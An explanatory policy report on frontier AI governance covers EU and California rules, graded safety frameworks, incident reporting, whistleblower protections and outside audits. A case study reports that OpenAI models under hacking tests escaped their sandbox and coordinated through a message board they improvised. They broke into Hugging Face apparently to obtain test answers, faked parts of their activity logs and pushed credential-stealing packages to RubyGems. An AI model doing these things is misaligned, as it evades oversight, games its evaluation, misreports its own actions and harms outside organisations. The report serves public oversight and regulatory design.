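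The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the most serious risks. A company that signs the safety chapter of the Code of Practice must give the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of completing it. The framework must cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. In it, the company must define measurable levels of risk, explain why it considers a given level acceptable, and estimate when its models will reach the next one. If the company changes the framework, it must tell the AI Office how and why.

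European officials see a developer's whole safety framework, while the public may get only a summary. In California anyone can read the framework, but no official has to judge whether it is good enough.

The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included about two dozen companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

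A company that refuses to sign the Code has to show another way that it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and the Commission has warned such companies to expect more requests for information. In return, Meta can argue for different measures, whereas a signatory has already accepted those in the Code. This is quite a mild penalty for refusing, but a company still can't avoid questions about its safety measures by promising nothing.

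### Why vague promises pay

Suppose one developer promises to hold back any model that completes more than 40 of 200 hacking tasks, while a competitor writes that it "may consider" delaying a model whose abilities it finds concerning. Both then build models that complete 55 of the tasks. Both companies can truthfully tell customers that they have a safety framework, but if the law requires them to follow it, the first must delay its release while the second can release its model immediately.

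A law that punishes only broken promises gives developers another reason to make vague ones. Before SB 53, a developer that broke a precise promise risked embarrassment. Now it also risks a fine, so its lawyers have an incentive to replace "will" with "may". Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but regard that exposure as part of a framework's purpose.

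Companies also have reasons to be precise. Engineers need to know when to stop, and some customers and employees prefer a company that commits itself. To see how these pressures balance out, Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of twelve companies.

They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0% if it did not mention the subject to 100% if its treatment was exemplary. Commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, a second scored the fourth, and two more reviewed all 780 scores.

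Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and OpenAI got 33%. Google DeepMind got 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk they would accept. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. But ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on saying how they decide whether to go ahead with a model.

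The grades assess only the companies' documents, so a company would score well if it promised a great deal and did none of it, and badly if its excellent habits were unwritten. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods and the first AI frameworks date from 2023. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

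To address the possible complaint that their criteria were impossible to meet, Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company achieved on each one. A hypothetical company that copied all of these written commitments would score 54%, three times the median. Some of the best scores came from companies that don't build the most capable models, which may find ambitious promises easier to make. Still, technical difficulty can't explain all of the gap, because the gap is also wide on governance, where the hypothetical company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Governance covers matters such as risk officers and audits, which banks have had for many years.

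The grading also showed that two companies had weakened their promises. In its draft of February 2025, xAI committed to letting outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. By August, it had removed the first promise and changed the second to "may notify". The final version also left out the draft's specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on hacking tests.

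An earlier version of Google DeepMind's safety rules gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration. The next version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also removed the names of the three internal councils responsible for decisions, and added that the company could consider how much risk its competitors were already creating.

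Neither company published a justification that would let outsiders tell whether it was correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment. SB 53 was not yet law when they made these changes, so fear of its fines explains at most a small part of them.

Some companies' safety rules also depend on what competitors release, so when one developer lowers its standards, the others' standards fall too, even if their written rules stay the same. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable an attack, and Google DeepMind measures some dangers against models that are already widely available. This comparison makes sense for each company individually, since withholding a model does little good if anyone can download an equivalent.

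### What OpenAI's framework guarantees

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how strongly each clause of that framework binds the people it applies to. Its scale runs from actions that a document allows, through those it encourages or requests, to those it demands. The paper finds that OpenAI's framework requests tests for a small minority of the 24 categories of AI risk in an MIT database, and demands them for none.

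The most important evidence is the chief executive's power over the Safety Advisory Group. He appoints the group, decides how much money and staff it gets, can reject its advice, and can make a decision without consulting it. The framework states explicitly that the group has no power to "filibuster".

The paper's title goes a little too far. No company policy can physically force a chief executive to obey it, so hardly any policy would count as demanding anything on this scale. Coggins and colleagues also describe the chief executive as co-leading the board's safety committee, but Sam Altman had left that committee in September 2024. The board can reverse his decisions, and Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for this arrangement. The framework can fairly be read as guaranteeing a procedure: the model is tested, advice is given, and a decision is made. It leaves the decision itself open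 except for a Critical model, where the wording is loose.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its central commitment, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models improved faster than its safety measures. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level would require to keep the risk acceptable.

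Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of its policy on 24 February, saying it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings for more than two years. The new version separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could automate AI research, for example, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects and close monitoring of its own development work. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, which it does not promise to meet alone. Under that standard, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe.

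Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stopped to build safeguards and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful company would lose influence and the ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It still promises to delay a very capable model as long as it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else.

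Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, argued that specific commitments had been a mistake and that public goals would work better. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. He noted that Karnofsky had not been at the company when it made them. In the forum debate *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another critic recalled Anthropic employees saying in conversation that the policy would change as the company learned more, but never that it depended on what other companies did.

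The old policy was somewhat more conditional than this critic remembered. The 2025 version, which Stelling and colleagues graded, already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that it would then add little to the total risk. Even so, turning that exception into a general principle is a big step. People had relied on Anthropic to keep its promise to pause even if pausing became expensive, and Anthropic withdrew the promise because of that possibility.

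The company weakened its rule but gave outsiders more information in return. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also explained the revision at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with unannounced edits elsewhere.

No outsider had to agree to the exchange. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

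Its argument also supports regulation. If being careful alone puts a company at a disadvantage, a rule that binds its competitors removes that disadvantage. Anthropic itself reaches this conclusion, writing that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must prove their models safe and whether the proof is good enough.

### A promise that an outsider could test

OpenAI's rule for Critical models shows how much a few extra sentences could do. In substance, the company promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A version that an inspector could check might read as follows, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

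> If a model completes 10 of the 50 attack tasks we have lodged with the regulator, or if any member of the Safety Advisory Group states in writing that it may be Critical, we will stop all training of that model within 72 hours. We will also stop all use of it, except for the safety tests listed in the annex. We will resume only when we have published our safeguards for Critical models and the outside evaluator named in the annex has confirmed in writing that they work. We will keep records of all computing work on the model for three years.

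An event with a specific date now triggers the rule. The rule replaces "further development" with all training, apart from a list of exceptions, and someone other than OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are adequate. The attack tasks stay secret because otherwise a developer could train its model to fail them, or an attacker could learn from them. An inspector with the computing records could determine in an afternoon whether the company complied.

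If this rule had been in force on 7 August, when OpenAI announced its finding about Astra, and a member of the advisory group had put the concern in writing that day, OpenAI would have had to stop all training of the model by 10 August. The Astra training that OpenAI described on 18 August would then have breached the rule, unless the company had already published its safeguards and obtained the evaluator's confirmation.

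Making a rule precise creates its own risks. The 50 tasks may measure the wrong thing, and a model that completes nine of them may be more dangerous than one that completes eleven. Members of the advisory group might hesitate to write down a doubt that would automatically cost the company millions of dollars. The rule therefore has two triggers, one mechanical and one based on judgement. It would still need regular revision, and somebody would have to check that each revision isn't simply a way for the company to avoid the rule.

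### Approval and a minimum that cannot fall

Under the enforced self-regulation that Braithwaite proposed in 1982, an agency would review each company's rules and could send back any that were too vague, so a company would gain nothing by writing "may consider". Reading every rulebook would be a lot of work for an agency that oversees thousands of factories, but there are perhaps a dozen frontier AI developers. With AI, the difficulty is speed. A regulator that took three months to review each version would still have been considering Anthropic's February policy when the company revised it twice in April. The regulator could reduce the delay by letting companies strengthen their rules at once and requiring approval only for changes that weaken them, although it is not always easy to tell which changes do.

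Approval also gives a company a strong defence. If a model causes harm despite an approved framework, the developer will point out that the government thought the rules were good enough. Officials who approved a poor framework will be reluctant to admit the mistake.

The other remedy is a public minimum for all developers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed one in its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The minimum would apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each company would still write its own framework, covering five areas of danger. For each area, the company would have to explain its tests and why they are sufficient, state its thresholds in terms of test results or the model's behaviour, and say when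 it will notify the government.

A federal regulator would then set minimum standards for these frameworks and review them on a fixed cycle. It would draw on companies' existing promises, research and inspection results, but make the final decision itself. The minimum could rise from one cycle to the next but never fall, though the regulator could relax a technical requirement if safety techniques improved and the public was no less safe. If a company and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or release would stop until they settled the dispute.

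Under ARI's proposal, government examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether that framework meets the minimum. Accredited private firms might eventually help with the first check, but the second would always stay with the government because its result determines what the law should require next. SB 53 provides only for the first check.

The calculations by Stelling and colleagues suggest that a regulator could start by requiring the best existing practice on each criterion. This would roughly triple the median score, and if a company claimed that a practice was impossible, the regulator could name a company that had promised it. A developer with strong safeguards would also have a reason to publish them, because the regulator might then impose them on its rivals. But a company that expected every improvement to become compulsory and permanent might keep its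 best ideas to itself, or not try them. Which effect would be stronger probably depends on how far ahead of its competitors the company is.

A minimum standard that cannot be lowered is also hard to correct. If a regulator made a useless test compulsory, it could drop the test only by proving that the public would be just as safe without it, which may be difficult to prove about any requirement in a field this young. ARI's blueprint addresses this partly by ending the whole scheme after nine years unless Congress renews it. Nine years is a long time in AI, but a bad standard that expires does less damage than a permanent one. The regulator could also learn that a standard is bad before then, because the blueprint requires developers to report incidents promptly and to file quarterly figures on how far AI is automating their research.

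## What companies must report to the authorities

Officials can read a company's promises in its safety framework, but they depend mostly on the company to learn what its models have done, because it holds the test results and computer logs. The law can require the company to report certain events, let officials demand documents, and protect employees who disclose information the company withholds.

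### From the event to the official

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and this report is the main way the public there learns about the model. Large developers must summarise their tests for catastrophic risk and the results. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no specific standards for these disclosures.

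The state's Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES, receives other information in confidence. Roughly every three months, a large developer must send it a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", of which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
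- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

If a frontier model running warehouse robots stops obeying commands and breaks a worker's arm, the incident counts as a loss of control causing bodily injury, and the developer must report it within 15 days of finding out. A developer that finds out on 3 March has until 18 March. If anyone is still in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

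The developer files its report through an online portal, which members of the public can also use through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The report must include the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. The developer may amend the report if it learns more later, but doesn't have to.

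Cal OES must review a developer's report but need not review one from the public. It may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The law's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from California's public records act, so journalists can't use that act to obtain them. From 2027, Cal OES will write a yearly report that combines the incidents and leaves out names. Because there are so few frontier developers, it may have to leave out many other details to keep them anonymous.

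*Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, from the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), points out that SB 53 does not let Cal OES order a technical investigation or a follow-up report. It also finds the quarterly summaries weak because they cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make. A company that examines its internal risks less closely therefore has less to report to the state.

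New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. When New York's law applies in January 2027, its deadline will be a fifth as long as California's. The EU uses the term "serious incident" instead, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines by type of harm.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
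|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable incident | Four kinds of critical safety incident, most of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Serious harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other harm |
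| Recipient | Cal OES; in an emergency, the police or another suitable authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| What becomes public | A yearly anonymised report | A yearly report by the office | No routine publication of incident reports |
| Internal deployment | Incidents count if they meet the definition; summaries of risk assessments every three months | Modelled on California's rules | Uncertain for models never placed on the EU market |

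### Europe's borrowed definition

The AI Act's duty to report depends on a definition of "serious incident" that legislators wrote when the Act dealt only with AI systems built for a particular purpose. They added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out but kept the old definition, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains. "Property" in that definition seems to mean physical objects. A model could therefore break into a company's servers and copy its files without causing a serious incident, unless the company ran critical infrastructure or the break-in violated fundamental rights.

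The European Commission has tried to close this gap by interpretation. Its guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice requires signatories to report them. Neither document binds a court, but only the Commission enforces these rules, so a developer that ignores its interpretation risks enforcement action.

Internal deployment is a bigger problem because the Act applies to models that a developer has placed on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers models still in development or used only inside the company. A developer could let its own researchers use its most dangerous model for months before any European duty to report clearly applied.

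### A duty to tell and a power to ask

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model without waiting for the developer to report it. This covers the documents the developer must keep, such as the record of how it tested the model, and any other information the Commission needs to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. The AI Office may start with informal talks. A formal request states its purpose, sets a deadline and lists the fines for false or incomplete answers. The Commission has had this power, and a separate power to test models, since 2 August 2026.

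A power to request information helps regulators only if they know what to ask about. In June 2026, no regulator had any reason to ask OpenAI whether its models were leaving each other messages in a software store. A reporting duty requires the company to disclose events without being asked. However, it covers only events that fit the definition of a reportable event, while regulators can ask about anything relevant to compliance.

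Officials could get some of the benefits of both by regularly asking broad questions. For example, the AI Office could ask each developer every quarter to list each time a model under test had reached the internet without permission. The developer would have to describe even events it considered too minor to report. The Office would still have to explain why it needed the answers to assess compliance.

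American officials have mostly asked AI companies for information after an incident. They knew to ask OpenAI about the 2026 incidents because the main one was already public. California's attorney general subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a similar demand by a coalition of 15 states.

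### Employees as a second source

An employee can tell officials about something the company has overlooked or withheld. California forbids employers from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this now protects an engineer who tells the authorities that his company failed to report a critical safety incident or lied about following its framework.

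Employees who want to report a danger that breaks no law have less protection. SB 53 protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition might include everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team, and a court may have to decide. The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. LawAI notes that a literal reading excludes a risk of 49 deaths. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a serious danger to one person.

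A covered employee can take such a warning to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Cal OES, which receives the companies' own incident reports, is not on the list. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act if nobody has broken the law, and LawAI found no federal authority with established jurisdiction over these risks.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel where employees can give warnings anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its response, and report the warnings and its responses to the board every quarter. It must also tell covered employees about their rights, and can do this through a yearly written notice that each of them acknowledges, according to the text on FindLaw.

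SB 53's protections for whistleblowers have some odd gaps. An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but if someone reveals his name and the company punishes him, he can sue under the law only if he also had reasonable cause to believe what he reported. The law doesn't protect contractors, although developers often hire them to attack models and look for dangerous abilities. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects contractors and whistleblowers' relatives who might suffer retaliation.

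The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for one with more than $500 million in revenue. An employee's lawsuit is a stronger deterrent. If the employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed them anyway.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out attacks, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) found a message board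 that some of them had improvised, and 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
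| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service; agents regain internet access and rebuild the message board |
| 10–12 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face users' credentials, then break into its servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the break-in |
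| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

How long OpenAI knew depends on whose knowledge counts. Somebody at the company had seen the essential warning signs about six weeks before the break-in. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, so they fixed the vulnerabilities they knew about and resumed the hacking tests. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some of the early signals could have prompted a response sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI went public within a day of making the connection, so its failure was in noticing the problem and telling its leaders.

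OpenAI at first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it later concluded that the models had resorted to unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. A "short and plain" report from July would not have included this conclusion, and SB 53 would not have required an update.

California did not require even a short report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident are easy to rule out. OpenAI had certainly lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt, and there is no sign of stolen weights or of damage near $1 billion.

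The fourth category, deception, is less clear. Mission Local describes an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that some agents faked parts of their activity logs. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and this one was designed to measure hacking. A state lawyer could therefore argue that the incident qualified, but would also have to show that it revealed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Because the duty applies only to frontier models, the lawyer would also need evidence that the main model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A LawAI commentary on the three state laws concludes that the answer "seems far from clear", a more cautious verdict than Snow's.

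OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. The model mainly responsible was a research model that the company never intended to release, so by itself it might not have triggered any duty under the AI Act. But GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act. Without it, the EU's claim to a report might have been no clearer than California's.

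OpenAI was less open about other incidents. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Reuters later linked its agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had got into outside organisations' systems, and SB 53 did not cover those cases either, according to Mission Local. All three companies volunteered some information, but outsiders cannot tell how many incidents they or other developers left out.

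### The warnings inside OpenAI

On 29 September *The New York Times* reported that two employees had emailed senior executives months before the breach to warn that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could be released on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed. Marcus (2026) reproduces the opening of the story in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

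If this account is right, senior people heard that monitoring was too weak and decided to carry on, so the failure went beyond one team not telling another what it had seen in late May. Incident reporting would not have revealed that senior people had been warned, because a warning is not an incident and SB 53 does not require a company to pass employees' warnings on to the state.

The law might have protected the two employees from retaliation, since executives count as people with authority over them. But they would have needed to be covered employees and to have reasonable cause either to fear a catastrophe on the scale the law defines or to believe that OpenAI was violating SB 53. A warning that monitoring is poor doesn't obviously meet either test. If they had used the anonymous channel, the board should at least have learned of the complaint in its quarterly update.

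A separate dispute followed in October over OpenAI's dismissal of safety staff who had been involved in investigating the breach. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that three former employees answered allegations about their dismissals in a public letter, and that OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement. The dispute may make other employees more careful about speaking up, although it does not establish that OpenAI punished anyone for doing so.

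### Near misses and what to do about them

SB 53 requires developers to report most kinds of incident only once someone has been hurt. Many dangerous industries also learn from near misses, which for AI would include a model that escapes but is caught without doing lasting damage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats how to handle near misses as one of the main design choices.

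LawAI's *Recommended Amendments* proposes that California require companies to report certain events whether or not they cause harm. These include someone gaining unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, a model autonomously carrying out a cyberattack, and a model circumventing its developer's controls. Officials can establish fairly easily whether such an event took place, but they and the companies could argue indefinitely about whether an event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

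Under this rule and the present 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have had until mid-June to report what its team saw in late May. That was more than three weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. Cal OES could not have stopped the tests, so the report might have changed nothing. But writing it would have required someone to decide what the episode meant, and might have alerted the leaders who later misread the July outage. Because a company might avoid looking closely for incidents it would have to report, LawAI would also require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them.

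Models under test probe the limits of their environment all the time, and OpenAI's review found that this became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. If companies had to report every attempt, a serious case could get lost among thousands of trivial ones. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and other Carnegie writers, calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It lists the sorting of incoming reports among the choices that will shape the law for years.

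LawAI would also require developers to report near misses and anything else they consider material to public safety, public health or national security. The requirement to report whatever they consider material is easy to comply with but also easy to evade. Executives who dismissed a warning about poor monitoring could sincerely have believed that an agent's brief access to the internet was immaterial. Reporting would therefore have to rely mainly on the list of observable events.

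LawAI also wants Cal OES to be able to add new kinds of reportable incident without waiting for the legislature, so that the law can keep up with the technology. LawAI would extend the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below 10²⁶ operations. The threshold already causes confusion. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI as a large frontier developer from public information. Cal OES also cannot currently share reports with other developers, so a company exposed to the same failure may have to discover it for itself.

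LawAI recommends that the EU's AI Office state clearly that companies must report attacks by models, as well as near misses that reveal a material increase in risk. It also suggests covering models used only internally if their actions have a substantial effect in the EU, though it is unsure whether the AI Act allows this.

Another option is to reward companies for reporting. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Accidents and crimes are excluded. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could similarly be more lenient with developers that report all their incidents. Exclusions would be just as important for AI, because without them a company whose model had damaged someone else's systems could avoid a penalty by reporting it.

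In August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to tighten cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites an expert who thinks such rules could also protect OpenAI's lead, since smaller competitors would find them harder to afford. That is a reason to be careful about which companies the rules cover, but the proposal may still be good even if it serves OpenAI's interests. Governor Gavin Newsom has since issued an executive order directing state agencies to recommend a new definition of a critical safety incident that would cover events like the Hugging Face breach.

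A better definition would still leave officials dependent on the company's account of what went wrong. METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. He may learn more through the lawsuit. LawAI proposes giving Cal OES its own power to compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved with outside experts, and publish its findings. Developers would have to preserve the evidence for five years.

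## Checks by outside auditors

An external auditor can test a company's account of what its models did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Most of what outsiders do today lacks that access. Researchers who attack a chatbot through its public website, or grade a published safety framework as Stelling and colleagues did, are not auditing in this sense.

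### What an auditor can check

People use the word "audit" for several jobs. The developer in the earlier example promised to hold back any model able to complete more than 40 of 200 hacking tasks. An auditor who tests the model reruns the 200 tasks independently. An auditor who checks compliance with the safety framework reads the test records and release approvals to see whether the company ran its test before the release and abided by the result. An auditor who examines internal controls checks whether the safeguards work. For example, if the company says its software stops any model under test from reaching the internet, the auditor can stage 50 harmless attempts and count how many get through.

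A company can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. If its framework prescribes a hacking test that is far too easy, the company can follow the framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model. Before the Hugging Face breach, another test of OpenAI's models would mainly have confirmed their hacking ability, which the company was already measuring. Staged attempts to leave the isolated environment would have been more useful, because they might have exposed the leak that some employees had seen in May.

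Under the White House accord, auditors check only whether a company's controls work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because harm can come from how models, hardware and management decisions combine, even if the company never releases the model. Their audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

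### An audit from scope to publication

METR's investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows how a deep audit proceeds. The nonprofit first had to settle the scope. It asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors may reach dangerous capabilities before it has safeguards for them. Even a good answer to that question does not show whether a thief could steal the company's model weights, and a reader who sees only that "METR audited Anthropic" could easily miss this limit.

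Anthropic next gave METR access that its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as "employee-like". Six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times. METR took no fee, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

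The records mattered at least as much as the interviews. According to METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic shared figures on how it trains its models and how much computing power each kind of training uses, the benchmark scores of internal models, forecasts for a future model, and its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. Almost none of this was available in public documents.

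METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to the benchmarks than its competitors do.

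METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed, also with uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. The benchmark data alone would hardly have supported a firm conclusion, so METR's assessment depended heavily on the internal evidence.

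### The report that Anthropic had already published

Anthropic had discussed the same acceleration in its August 2026 risk report, writing in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, where the company's central estimate was just below two, according to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It judged that the public report understated what was happening, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

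The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because a doubling has consequences under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model developer reaches the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI could plausibly be the cause. Public wording that put the company below two therefore also suggested that it was below its own threshold.

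In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review or see the unredacted report, went further and read the findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

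In the same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's findings may have hastened the announcement, though Anthropic was evidently close to making it anyway.

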